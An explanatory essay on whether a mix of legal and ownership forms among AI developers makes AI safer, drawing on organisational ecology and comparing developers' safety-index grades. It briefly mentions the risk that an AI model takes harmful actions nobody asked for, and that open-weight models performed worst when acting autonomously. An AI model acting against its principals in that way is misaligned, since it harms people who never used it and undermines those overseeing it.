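# Does a Diversity of Institutional Forms Among AI Developers Improve Safety?

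## What kinds of organisation build advanced AI, and what would "safer" mean?

Advanced artificial intelligence comes from a small group of organisations with enough data, computing power and skilled staff to train large general-purpose models. Their legal structures differ considerably. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a charity and is now a company controlled by one. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has traded on the Nasdaq stock exchange since November 2026, but a trust with no financial stake in it chooses part of its board. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, is a division of Alphabet, Google's listed parent. Elon Musk's xAI belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX. Some governments and philanthropists also fund models, mostly smaller ones.

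Advanced AI models carry risks for people who never bought or used them. Someone may use a model to break into computer systems, or the model may take harmful actions that nobody asked for. Vonk (2026) points out in *Anthropic goes public* that Anthropic put the second possibility first in the list of risks it gave investors. Founders at several developers responded to such worries by designing unusual companies, and much of the debate since has been about which design works best. It is a separate question whether a mix of charities, mission-bound companies, ordinary corporations and public projects would handle a dangerous technology better than a group of near-identical firms.

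### What makes one form different from another

An organisation's institutional form is its legal purpose, its owners and funders, and the rules for who appoints and removes its board.

In an ordinary technology start-up, the three answers are the same: investors fund the company, can remove its directors, and are the people it exists to make money for. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms usually buy preferred shares, take board seats and often hold most of the votes, so the board answers to them. Through the board, they can hire and fire senior managers, approve budgets and decide to sell the company. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each started with at least one different answer.

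Legal purpose matters because it limits what directors may do with other people's money. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes an example from the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis. Even if Twitter's directors had thought in 2022 that Musk was the wrong person to own a public forum, in Gadinis's view they would have breached their duty to shareholders by rejecting his offer, because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that the law requires to weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, so its board could also have considered the public forum. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. The few others with listed shares, including the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller.

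However, Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, two academics, note in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026) that courts generally defer to the board on how to weigh the public interest. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* concedes that the legal form permits directors to consider the public without making them answerable to it. A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, reports that xAI registered in Nevada as a standard company in March 2023, became a benefit corporation a month later and ended that status in May 2024. xAI was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation in May 2025.

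So it matters who can dismiss directors who neglect the purpose. At OpenAI, the parent charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's whole board. Anthropic's trust elects three of seven directors and nominates a fourth, whose appointment needs the consent of a committee that the founders will probably control. At SpaceX, Musk can dismiss directors because he holds more than 80% of the votes, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk's dream to consolidate his business empire hit a wall*.

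Funders can influence an organisation in ways its charter does not mention. The Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2, is a Seattle charity that the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in 2014, and GeekWire reports that it still gets major funding from an Allen philanthropic fund. Early in 2026 the Allen foundation shifted towards applied uses of AI and began to fund the institute proposal by proposal. GeekWire found that this change contributed to the departure of several top researchers, including the chief executive, Ali Farhadi. Ai2 remained a charity throughout, and its interim chief executive said its mission had not changed.

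Anthropic's funders are a more unusual mix. The company raised about $91.6 billion from its public offering, before fees, and sold another $26 billion of shares privately. Anthropic (2026) lists the private buyers as Google, Microsoft and five firms in the chip business: NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC. Their shares carry no vote, but Google is still financing a direct competitor, and a company that supplies scarce chips may have influence without a vote.

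The table gives one example of each main kind.

| Kind | Example | What it is legally for | Who can remove its directors | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Ai2 | Scientific and charitable work | No shareholders; Paul Allen's sister Jody sits on the board | An Allen fund, with grants from the US National Science Foundation, Nvidia and Google |
| Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit or trust | Anthropic | Profit, weighed against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit | A trust for some seats, shareholders led by the founders for others | Customers, public shareholders, technology companies |
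| Division of a listed corporation | Google DeepMind | No separate purpose; Alphabet is an ordinary for-profit company | Alphabet, as parent | Alphabet's revenue, chiefly from advertising |
| Founder-controlled firm | xAI, inside SpaceX | Ordinary for-profit business | Elon Musk | SpaceX's shareholders and customers |
| State-backed company | Humain, Saudi Arabia | Commercial business in support of national AI plans | The Saudi sovereign wealth fund, as main owner | The sovereign wealth fund |
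| Public research project | Apertus, Switzerland | Research and teaching under federal law | The Swiss government, which appoints the heads of the two universities involved | Swiss taxpayers |

The Saudi fund launched Humain in May 2025. In September 2025, the federal universities in Zurich and Lausanne and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open language model.

These six differ greatly in capability. A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. Anthropic and Google DeepMind are clear cases and xAI competes with them, while Ai2, Humain and the Apertus team are well behind. Money explains much of the gap. Ai2's expenses in 2024 were $145 million, according to ProPublica's *The Allen Institute For Artificial Intelligence*, whereas Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone was $17 billion, more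 than a hundred times as much. Ai2 remains active, and on 30 November 2026 it announced another week of open releases. But Bishop (2026), in *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*, reports as news a gift of about $5 million plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, which is a fairly clear sign of how small the charitable end of the field is.

The rows also overlap. SpaceX went public in June 2026, raising $75 billion according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), so xAI, like Google DeepMind, is now part of a listed corporation. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held about half of its votes. Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of its votes, which moves it closer to the founder-controlled row. OpenAI may also go public. It filed confidential paperwork in June 2026 but had not settled on timing, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI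 files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects a listing in 2027. A listing changes who funds a company, but not necessarily who can remove its board.

"National champion" is a common label for a company, private or state-owned, that a government favours with money, computing power or contracts in order to secure domestic AI. Examples include Humain and Mistral AI, a private French company in which the French state investment bank holds a stake. The label can apply to more than one of the forms in the table because it describes a company's relationship with a government.

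### Number of developers and variety of forms

Ten developers with the same kind of charter, owners and board rules are ten competitors and one form. A standard index separates the two ideas. Let each form's share of the field be p₁, p₂ and so on. Then

diversity = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₖ²)

The result is the chance that two random picks from the field, with the first put back before the second, have different forms. It is zero when everyone has the same form, and at most 1 − 1/k when there are k forms. Ecologists use the same formula for species. Competition authorities measure concentration using the sum of squares alone, applied to firms' market shares.

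Take ten developers spread evenly over five forms, two in each. Every form has a share of 0.2, the squares add up to 5 × 0.04 = 0.20, and the index is 0.80, the highest that five forms allow. Now count computing power in place of heads, and suppose that one form holds 90% of it and the other four hold 2.5% each. The squares come to 0.81 + 4 × 0.000625 = 0.8125, and the index falls to about 0.19. Nobody merged or closed down between the two calculations. The ten organisations are all still there, but a pair of draws weighted by computing power will land on the dominant form about four times in five. (Dividing 1 by the sum of squares gives an "effective number" of forms, which drops from 5 to about 1.2.)

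Mergers and conversions affect the number of developers and the diversity of their forms differently, so tracking only one of these can miss a change. If the two charities among the ten developers become public benefit corporations, there are still ten developers, but the headcount shares become 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the diversity index falls from 0.80 to 0.72. If the two charities instead merge and keep their combined computing power, the number of developers falls to nine, but diversity by computing power does not change.

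The index also depends on how developers are classified. The Future of Life Institute describes the legal form of eight developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations with a nonprofit or trust above them, and the other six are for-profit companies without one. With these two categories, the headcount index is 1 − (0.25² + 0.75²), or about 0.38. But one could reasonably split the six further, with Meta, xAI and DeepSeek as founder-controlled firms, Google DeepMind and Alibaba Cloud as divisions of listed corporations, and Z.ai, whose backers include Chinese municipal funds, as state-backed. The index for the same eight developers would then be 0.72.

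Eldar and Ørberg draw a finer distinction between OpenAI and Anthropic. They class Anthropic as a company that exists mainly to pursue its mission, and OpenAI, since its 2025 restructuring, as one that mainly earns income for its parent charity to spend on other good causes. The formula treats any two forms as equally different, so it cannot be used to judge whether this distinction matters more or less than the one between either company and Alphabet.

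### Two meanings of "safer"

"Safer" can refer to what a developer visibly does or to the harm avoided. A developer may test models for dangerous capabilities before release, publish the results, or delay a release when the results look bad. Several large developers have gathered such commitments into a safety framework, a published set of rules on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. Harm avoided means the break-ins, accidents and deaths that would have happened under a different arrangement.

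Nearly everyone cares about how much harm is avoided, but nearly all the evidence is about practices. A case from Anthropic's prospectus shows why. In their letter, the founders say they first kept a model from wide release because its hacking abilities had become too advanced, and they cite this as proof that the company will move slowly when it must. Outsiders can confirm that Anthropic restricted the model, but not how many attacks the delay prevented, because that depends on what criminals would have done with a model they never had.

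The worst harms are also rare, so a record without any is weak evidence of safety. If, to use invented numbers, careless developers each had a 1% chance per year of causing a disaster and careful ones had a 0.5% chance, ten careless developers would have about a 61% chance of going five years without a disaster, compared with about 78% for ten careful ones. Five years without a disaster should therefore make an observer only slightly more confident that the developers are careful. If the ten developers were split evenly among five institutional forms, there would be only two of each, making it almost impossible to compare the forms' safety from their records.

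Smaller incidents are less rare, but counting them can mislead in other ways. A developer with a billion users will have more incidents than one with a thousand, and a developer that looks hard for problems and publishes them will seem worse than one that does neither. Legal form can by itself change how much a developer reports. Gadinis expects more information from Anthropic now that it is listed, partly because securities law requires it and partly because investors will ask. He may well be right, but more disclosure for those reasons would be weak evidence that the models had become less dangerous.

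Practices are still worth measuring. A developer that never tests for a dangerous capability will learn about it only after release, from customers or news reports. But it is an assumption that better practices lead to less harm, and it is more likely to hold for some practices, such as keeping a dangerous model off the market, than for others, such as publishing a document about it.

### Direct, spillover and learning effects

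"Diversity makes AI safer" runs together three claims, any of which can be true while the others are false.

The direct effect is the difference a developer's institutional form makes to its own safety. Eldar and Ørberg argue that there is such an effect, based on how Anthropic and OpenAI approached contracts with the Pentagon. In their account, a company built to generate income for charity can excuse a controversial contract by the money it brings in, which is harder for a company built around safe AI. The reasoning is plausible, but the evidence comes from two companies and one dispute. Founders also choose their company's form, so cautious founders may pick a cautious charter and would perhaps have behaved much the same without it.

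The spillover effect is the difference one developer's form makes to the safety of other developers. A mission-bound company might publish a testing method that an ordinary corporation then feels obliged to match. Spillovers can also be harmful. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, whom Ortutay interviewed, wonders whether competition from open Chinese models that answer almost anything will lead Anthropic and OpenAI to loosen their guardrails.

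The learning effect is the gain to the whole field from trying, comparing and copying different arrangements. For this to happen, the arrangements have to differ in ways that matter, outsiders have to be able to see the results and trace them to the arrangement, and someone has to be free to copy what worked. The second condition is the hardest to meet when the results are avoided harms.

The direct effect alone is not an argument for variety, though people often use it as one. If trust-controlled companies are the safest, the field is safest when every developer is a trust-controlled company, and each charity or founder-controlled firm makes it less safe. Variety also doesn't lower the average number of accidents when nobody knows which form is safest. Suppose one form has a 1% yearly chance of an accident and another has 2%, and nobody can tell which is which. Ten developers of a single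 form, picked blindly, will cause 0.15 accidents a year on average, and so will five of each. Mixing narrows the range of outcomes, which has some value as insurance, but it lowers the average only if developers of different forms change how the others behave, or if the field finds out which form is safer and acts on it.

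## How do organisational forms arise, survive and disappear?

Organisational ecology is the branch of sociology that studies whole populations of organisations, such as every labour union in a country, and tries to explain how quickly they open, grow, change and close. Michael Hannan and John Freeman proposed the approach in 1977, in *The Population Ecology of Organizations*. They thought that organisations mostly stay as they are, and that a population changes through selection, as some of its members grow or survive while others shrink or disappear. Most theorists at the time assumed instead that organisations adapt, because managers notice that the world has changed and redesign the firm to suit it.

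If AI developers can easily change their organisational form, losing a form matters little, because a company can become a charity or give a trust authority over its board whenever that becomes useful. If they can't, the mix of forms depends on who founds new developers and which existing ones survive, and a form that disappears may be slow to return.

### Founding conditions that persist

In 1965, the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued that founders build organisations from the laws, labour market, sources of money and known ways of organising work available in their own period. His example in *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (1986), an essay from his selected papers, is the urban building trade. Specialised craftsmen, a subcontractor for each craft, craft unions and a contract between builder and client all developed in European cities before the industrial revolution.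 This arrangement needed dense settlement, contracts that courts would enforce, and wage workers who were free to move from job to job. It persisted after that period, partly because it suits building work and partly because of tradition and vested interests.

Later writers called this persistence "imprinting". *Social Structure & Organizations*, a guide to the 1965 chapter by the podcast Talking About Organizations, adds that the original forms often lasted despite efforts to change them. A form that lasts because it works is worth more to the public than one that lasts because insiders benefit from it, but we can't tell from a form's age alone why it has lasted.

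By Stinchcombe's reasoning, the year a developer was founded should help explain its form. OpenAI started as a charity in 2015, when donors could still pay for competitive research. A new frontier developer now needs billions of dollars for chips, and few donors can give that much, so new entrants will probably start with backing from investors or a government.

Stinchcombe also thought that new organisations, especially new kinds of organisation, run a high risk of failure because their staff are strangers, their roles are unsettled, and outsiders have no reason yet to trust them. He called this the liability of newness. Yang and Aldrich (2017), in *"The liability of newness" revisited*, pointed out that earlier tests relied on registers of established firms and so missed the months of setting up that worried Stinchcombe most. They used an American survey that screened 31,845 people in 2005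 to find those who had just begun to start a business, then tracked the month in which each founder completed steps such as writing a plan or earning a first payment. The early risk of failure was much higher than earlier research had found. Few conditions at founding reduced this risk. Raising more money, establishing routines and winning outside recognition reduced it far more, even after Yang and Aldrich controlled for financial performance.

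Their result weakens a strong version of imprinting, in which a founder's first decisions determine an organisation's fate. But they measured survival, and a business can keep its original structure even if its survival depends on what its founders do later.

### Why organisations resist change

Hannan and Freeman explained in a 1984 article why structures might last. Customers, investors and regulators prefer organisations that deliver the same quality every time and can account for their decisions. Both require stable routines, which are hard to change. Selection therefore tends to favour organisations that change little, a property they called structural inertia. They applied the argument to an organisation's core features: its mission, lines of authority, basic technology and market strategy. Institutional form falls mostly under the first two.

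Haveman and David (2008), in *Ecologists and Institutionalists*, review the eight obstacles to change that the 1984 article proposed. The four internal obstacles are money already sunk in equipment and specialised staff, the limited information that reaches managers, vested interests, and a history that justifies the present arrangement. The four external obstacles are legal and economic barriers to entering or leaving a market, poor information about conditions outside the firm, the risk of losing legitimacy, and the fact that a strategy that works for one firm may not work once every firm adopts it.

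Changing form can affect an organisation's survival in two ways. Suppose a charity converts into a company. The conversion takes months of legal work and may drive away staff who wanted to work for a charity, however good the new form is. Organisational ecologists call this the process effect, and they expect it to be harmful. The content effect is the effect of the new form itself, which may suit the organisation's surroundings better or worse than the old one. It may suit them better, for instance, by letting the organisation sell shares.

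Haveman and David report that studies have generally found that change harms organisations. In one study of young technology firms in California, those that changed their founding model for managing employees grew more slowly in market value and failed more often. Hiring a chief executive from outside also slowed growth, but it did not raise the failure rate. Investors apparently minded a new chief executive less than a new way of managing employees, which suggests that changing an AI developer's stated purpose could harm it more than changing its leadership.

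If change is dangerous, a population of organisations should become more rigid over time, since its more changeable members fail more often. In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) proved that median inertia rises in a closed population, meaning one that newcomers do not join. The effect is stronger where structures are intricate and opaque, as they seem to be in a company with a foundation or a trust above it. However, the theorem assumes that change is dangerous, and a developer that gains tens of billions of dollars by converting may well become safer from failure.

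### Why rare forms stay rare

The founders of the first few organisations of a new kind have to defend the design as well as the purpose. Lawyers have no template for it and investors don't know how to value it. Each further example makes the form more familiar, and it also trains people who may later start another. At some point competition takes over, because the organisations need the same staff, money and customers, and the established ones may resist newcomers. The rate of founding should therefore rise at first with the number of organisations, N, and later fall. Ecologists call N the density of the population, and a simple model of the relationship is

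founding rate ∝ exp(aN − bN²)

Here a is how much legitimacy each organisation adds, and b is the strength of competition. Because b multiplies the square of N, competition has little effect in a small population and dominates in a large one. The rate is highest where a − 2bN = 0, or N = a/(2b).

With the invented values a = 0.10 and b = 0.002, the founding rate peaks at N = 25, at exp(1.25), or about 3.5 times its level at N = 0. It is 2.2 times that level at N = 10, equal to it at N = 50, and 0.3 times it at N = 60. Failure rates should do the opposite, falling first and then rising.

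A rare form is therefore fragile regardless of its merits. If the curve describes AI charities and five out of ten become companies, the founding rate for new charities drops from 2.2 to about 1.6 times the starting level, so each conversion makes the next charity a little harder to start.

Hannan and Freeman (1987), in *The Ecology of Organizational Founding*, tested the idea on national labour unions in the United States. They collected the histories of 633 unions between 1836 and 1985 and counted 479 foundings, leaving out unions that arose from mergers or splits. Their equation was slightly different:

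founding rate = N^α · exp(βN² + other influences)

where α should be positive and β negative. This curve also rises and then falls, with its peak at N = √(α/−2β), but it starts from zero when there are no unions at all. Curves of the expected shape fitted the data best. The number of foundings in the previous year also had a curved effect, which is consistent with founders taking a wave of new unions as encouragement until the wave has used up the available organisers and members.

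The number of unions levelled off about 40 years before their membership began to grow very rapidly. Counting organisations can therefore give a quite different history of a population from measuring their size. Likewise, counting AI developers can give a quite different history from measuring their computing power.

Hannan and Freeman also divided the unions into craft unions, which organised a single trade, and industrial unions, which organised everyone in an industry. As industrial unions multiplied, founders started fewer craft unions, but the number of craft unions did not affect how many industrial unions were founded. If competition between forms is similarly one-sided in AI, a growing number of well-funded companies could reduce the number of new charities by hiring the people who would have started them, while the charities would hardly affect the companies.

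Forms can also help each other. Haveman and David describe a study of telephone companies in Iowa, some commercial and some mutual, meaning non-profit. Failure rates rose with the number of commercial companies nearby and with the number of companies of either kind further away. Only nearby mutual companies had a helpful effect. This is one of the few studies in the ecological literature to compare the effects of profit-making and non-profit neighbours. It shows that the two can differ in how they affect survival, but it doesn't show whether the telephones worked better.

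The benefit of numbers also depends on whether outsiders see the organisations as a single form. In the market for disk arrays, a type of computer storage, most producers came from other industries and still identified mainly with those. Their growing number did not establish "disk-array producer" as a recognised form. Mission-bound AI companies might have the same difficulty. OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust work so differently that investors familiar with one may still have to learn the other from scratch.

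### Large generalists and small specialists

Small organisations can survive as a market becomes concentrated. Glenn Carroll, another organisational ecologist, explained why in a 1985 study of newspapers, and Haveman and David set out the argument, which ecologists call resource partitioning. It applies to markets where large producers have lower costs and where most demand is for similar products, while the rest is more varied. Generalists, which sell broadly appealing products, compete for mainstream customers. Because size lowers costs, a few of them grow and the rest fail. The survivors focus even more on mainstream customers and neglect people with unusual tastes, and specialists then move in to serve those customers. More intense competition among large generalists can therefore reduce the number of generalists and increase the number of specialists.

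American beer is the best-known example. AcaWiki's *Why the microbrewery movement?*, a summary of a study by Carroll and Anand Swaminathan, describes how a few very large brewers came to dominate the market over 20 years, just as the number of small brewers rose sharply. The large brewers could not easily copy the newcomers. Haveman and David explain that drinkers wanted, among other things, a beer that seemed authentic, and a mass producer had trouble presenting itself as a small one.

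AI meets some of these conditions. Training costs favour size, and the largest developers all sell general-purpose assistants to much the same customers. That leaves room for specialists, such as an institute that publishes everything about its models or a public project that serves a national language. Ai2 and the Swiss Apertus team roughly fit these descriptions. But a small AI developer usually can't train a model as capable as a large one's, whereas a small brewer can make beer as strong as a large brewer's. Resource partitioning might therefore preserve many charities and public projects while developers of a single organisational form hold nearly all frontier computing power. Ai2 could still affect safety at the frontier by publishing methods that others adopt, but other developers would still build the most dangerous models.

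### Varied forms as a stock of solutions

Hannan and Freeman wanted to explain why organisations vary, but they also thought the variety was useful to society. According to a reader's notes on their 1989 book *Organizational Ecology*, published online as *Hannan & Freeman* (2016), they argued that nobody knows which kind of organisation future conditions will call for. If a suitable kind already exists, society can shift money and people into it, which is faster than waiting for someone to invent it. Existing forms therefore serve as a stock of possible solutions, even when some of them look inferior today.

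The argument depends on inertia, because if every organisation could change form overnight, there would be no reason to keep unfashionable forms going. It also depends on the preserved form being usable when needed. If several governments decided after a serious accident that only public bodies should train the most capable models, a country with a working public laboratory could expand it, while a country without one would have to recruit a team, buy chips and learn to run large training jobs during the emergency. But a public laboratory that had trained only small models would provide much less of a head start, so keeping a token example of each form may not be enough.

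Hannan and Freeman argued for this benefit but didn't measure it. In their union paper, they cite Hannan's suggestion that the diversity of organisations affects how quickly a society can adjust to uncertain conditions, but they study why the number of organisations changes and leave the consequences aside. They do state that if foundings stopped altogether, diversity could only fall, as one form after another lost out in competition.

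According to the notes, Hannan and Freeman thought it was rarely justified to treat selection among organisations as a process that finds the best design, because social conditions keep changing. The forms that disappear may therefore not all be bad ones. A form could also be excellent at surviving without being any good at protecting the public.

### Selection need not favour safety

Suppose three AI developers are the same size and have safety scores of 3, 2 and 1, where a higher score means safer conduct. Over some period, none of them changes its policies, but the safest stays the same size (a growth factor of 1.0), the middle one grows by half (1.5) and the least safe doubles (2.0).

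At the start the average safety score is 2. At the end the developers' sizes are 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, so the average weighted by size is

(3 × 1.0 + 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 2.0) / 4.5 = 8 / 4.5 ≈ 1.78

A typical user, or a typical unit of computing power, is now in less careful hands. The population geneticist George Price found a general formula for changes like this one in 1970. For developers that start at equal size, it is

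change in average = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w · Δz) / w̄

where z is a developer's safety score, w is its growth factor, w̄ is the average growth factor and Δz is the change in the developer's own score. Cov stands for covariance, which is negative when safer developers grow more slowly, and E for a simple average across developers. The first term is the effect of selection. Here the covariance is 8/3 − (1.5 × 2) = −1/3, and dividing by 1.5 gives −0.22, which is the whole of the fall. The second term is zero because nobody changed.

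If the same growth rates continue for two more periods, the average drops to 1.43. The diversity index by size, treating each developer as a separate form, falls from 0.67 to 0.50. Safety and variety have both fallen, although all three developers are still in business and behaving as they did at the start.

If the fastest-growing developer copies enough of its rivals' precautions to raise its score from 1 to 1.5, the second term becomes (2.0 × 0.5 / 3) / 1.5 = 0.22, and the average stays at 2. The same improvement at the slowest-growing developer would add only 0.11, because fewer people use its models. A safety practice therefore raises the average most when the fastest-growing developers adopt it. But imitation can also lower the average, because developers may copy whoever is growing fastest. If the safest developer decides that caution is slowing its growth and lowers its score from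 3 to 2 while the others keep theirs, the average falls to 1.56.

Whether selection among AI developers raises or lowers average safety depends on the sign of the covariance between safety and growth. If customers prefer reliable models enough for safer developers to grow faster, the average rises. Reversing the growth factors in the example raises it from 2 to 2.22. Findings from organisational ecology give little reason to expect this by default. Haveman and David report that larger organisations generally fail less often, and that some of the survival advantage early studies attributed to age was due to size. Size protects careless developers as well as careful ones. Average safety could also rise while one company remained reckless enough to cause a catastrophe on its own.

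### Convergence

Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked in 1983 why organisations in the same field look so alike. Hannan and Freeman had asked why there are so many kinds of organisation, a starting point that AcaWiki's *The population ecology of organizations* calls "completely at odds" with DiMaggio and Powell's. DiMaggio and Powell thought that a young field may contain varied arrangements, but that its members become steadily more similar as it matures. They called this convergence isomorphism.

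They described three ways organisations become alike. Governments and powerful partners may demand the same things of everyone, as when a regulator requires every developer to file the same kind of report. Managers who are unsure what works may copy an organisation that seems successful. And people who trained together, read the same research and move between employers carry the same ideas of good practice. The conditions for all three exist in AI, which has new laws, great uncertainty and a small pool of researchers who change jobs often.

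The two theories are partly compatible, because selection can remove variety by shrinking some forms and convergence can remove it by making the survivors alike. Convergence enters the Price equation through the second term, and its effect on safety depends on what developers copy. If they copy a good test for dangerous capabilities, average safety rises. If they copy a weak test because having one has become normal, average safety may not change, even though every developer appears more responsible. DiMaggio and Powell expected the second case to be common. In their account, early adopters of a practice often want to perform better, while later adopters are more likely to want to look legitimate.

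Developers can also converge in practice while keeping different legal forms. A charity, a trust-controlled company and a division of Alphabet could all follow the same testing rules, written by people with the same training. A diversity index based on legal form would not change, but outsiders would learn little by comparing the three.

### How well the theory fits AI

The most common objection to organisational ecology is that firms adapt more than the theory allows. Haveman and David collect considerable evidence for this, much of it from ecologists. Some organisations benefited from diversifying after a large shift in outside conditions. Others changed without harm because their supporters approved and were willing to pay for it, or because they had close ties to government and community bodies. Organisations that have changed before are more likely to change again. Change may help poorly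 performing firms but usually harms successful ones.

AI developers have also changed their legal forms with less trouble than the 1984 article would suggest. OpenAI and xAI both kept building leading models after changing theirs. A few well-known cases can't establish how often developers succeed after such a change, and those that converted and then failed would attract less attention. Still, inertia seems to do little to protect unusual forms in AI. This is a concern for anyone who values variety, because a developer that can easily adopt a public purpose can usually drop it just as easily.

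There are also too few AI developers for the methods that organisational ecologists normally use. Hannan and Freeman had 479 union foundings spread over 150 years, and the number of unions stayed within a fairly narrow range from 1910 to 1985, so they could see what happened after growth stopped. There are only a few dozen serious developers of large AI models, and most are less than fifteen years old. If an average of four were founded each year, chance alone could easily produce two in one year and six in another, so it would take a long time to tell a turning point in the curve from noise. Data on failed attempts are also missing. Hannan and Freeman declined to model individual would-be founders of unions because history mostly records the groups that succeeded, and there is similarly no list of AI charities that never found a donor.

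Survival in AI also depends on a few very rich backers, some of them competitors or governments. A developer can therefore survive years of losses, or disappear because one backer loses interest, largely regardless of how many similar organisations exist. Organisational ecologists have mostly studied founding, failure, growth, performance and change, and have rarely measured harm to outsiders, so even their best-supported results apply to safety only with a further assumption about which developers grow.

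Finally, natural selection works on variations that nobody planned, whereas the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic chose their forms deliberately, with safety in mind. Hannan and Freeman offered a partial answer, which the notes on their book explain: a Darwinian account can still apply to deliberate choices if intentions and results are only loosely connected, either because an organisation's members want different things or because nobody knows which actions will achieve which goals. Both conditions hold in AI. OpenAI's founders intended a charity that would not need to earn a return, but within a few years the cost of computing power had pushed them towards investors.

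## Do safety ratings differ between kinds of developer?

The two large AI developers with a legally stated public purpose, Anthropic and OpenAI, get better safety ratings than most of their competitors. It is hard to tell whether their institutional form is the reason, because both are also American companies founded by people already worried about AI risk.

### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison is the latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, press reports, test results and a survey. They sorted it into 37 indicators under six headings: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside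 experts gave the companies letter grades under the headings they knew best. The institute converted these to numbers, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

The table also shows the scores from the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | July 2026 | December 2025 | Kind of company | Owned in | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
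| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.67 | Public benefit corporation with a trust | US | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.31 | Public benefit corporation under a charity | US | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 2.08 | Part of a listed group | US | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.10 | Part of a listed group | US | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 1.12 | Company with municipal funds among its backers | China | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.98 | Part of a listed group | China | No |
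| xAI | 0.65 | 1.17 | Founder-controlled | US | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 1.02 | Founder-controlled | China | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Not graded | Private company with a state bank among its owners | France | No |

The two public benefit corporations average 2.47, the three developers that belong to large listed groups average 1.40, and the other four companies average 0.58. No company scored above a C+, so the differences are between mediocre and poor grades.

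The order of the groups doesn't depend much on how we classify the companies, and the public benefit corporations come first under each classification. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public shortly after the institute stopped collecting evidence. If we count xAI as listed, the average for listed companies falls to 1.21 and the remaining three companies average 0.56. If we instead count Meta as founder-controlled, alongside xAI and DeepSeek, those three average 0.81 and the two remaining listed companies average 1.44.

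Ratings vary a lot within each group, though. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, but OpenAI's score is 0.38 points below Anthropic's and only 0.27 points above that of Google DeepMind, an ordinary corporate division. Scores in the listed group range from 0.87 to 2.01, so knowing that a developer is part of a large listed company doesn't help much in predicting its rating.

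### Form, country and founders

Ratings for the same nine companies also differ clearly by country. The five US-owned developers average 1.78, the three Chinese developers average 0.74, and the one European developer scored 0.33. Both public benefit corporations are American, so some of their apparent advantage could be due to their country rather than their legal form.

Anthropic and OpenAI lead the other seven companies by 1.54 points on average. Their lead over the other three American companies is about a quarter smaller, at 1.14 points. With fewer companies in the comparison, the lead is also easier to attribute to chance. If form made no difference and we assigned the label "public benefit corporation" to two of the nine companies at random, the top two would both get it one time in 36. Among the five American companies, they would both get it one time in ten.

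We can't do the reverse check of comparing public benefit corporations across countries, because the index covers none outside the United States. We also have too few scores to adjust for everything at once. A standard statistical model with three kinds of company and three regions estimates five numbers from nine scores. Adding wealth and founders' beliefs would bring that to seven, and a model that estimates seven numbers will fit almost any nine scores quite well.

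Some of the rival explanations look weak on their own. Money doesn't guarantee a good rating, since SpaceX's purchase valued xAI at about $250 billion and Meta is richer than most of the companies above or below it. Strict regulation at home doesn't guarantee one either, because Mistral came last despite being based in the European Union, which has some of the most demanding AI rules. (Those rules also apply to American companies that sell in Europe, which blurs any comparison by country.)

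Founders' and managers' beliefs are harder to rule out as an explanation for the scores. Google DeepMind has no special legal purpose, but its chief executive has said he would support a pause in AI development, and it scores nearly as well as OpenAI. Meta's score rose by 0.22 between the two editions, though its legal form did not change. The reviewers noticed that its attitude to the risks of advanced AI had shifted after a change of leadership. The scores may therefore reflect the founders' caution more than the charters they chose.

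The Chinese companies may have scored low partly because the institute could see less of their safety work. It told its reviewers that American companies often make voluntary safety commitments, while Chinese companies mostly respond to binding rules, government standards and drafts of future rules. A Chinese developer may therefore have less to publish even when it does comparable work. The grades for current harms, which depend more on models' performance in safety tests and on reported incidents, give this idea some support. The five American companies average about 1.5 on current harms and the three Chinese ones about 1.4, a far smaller gap than in the overall scores. Anthropic and OpenAI still average about 2.35, but OpenAI's grade, a C, is the same as Google DeepMind's.

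Release policy also complicates the comparison. All three Chinese companies and Mistral publish open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download and modify, so outsiders can remove the safeguards. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports that open-weight models performed worst in a recent comparison of how leading models behave when they act on their own. It isn't obvious whether to adjust for release policy, because if a company's institutional form influences that policy, adjusting for it would hide part of the form's effect on safety.

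### What the grades measure

The comparison is slightly circular, because "Company Structure & Mandate" is one of the 37 indicators. The institute thinks public benefit status can protect safety from financial pressure, so Anthropic and OpenAI get some credit just for their legal form.

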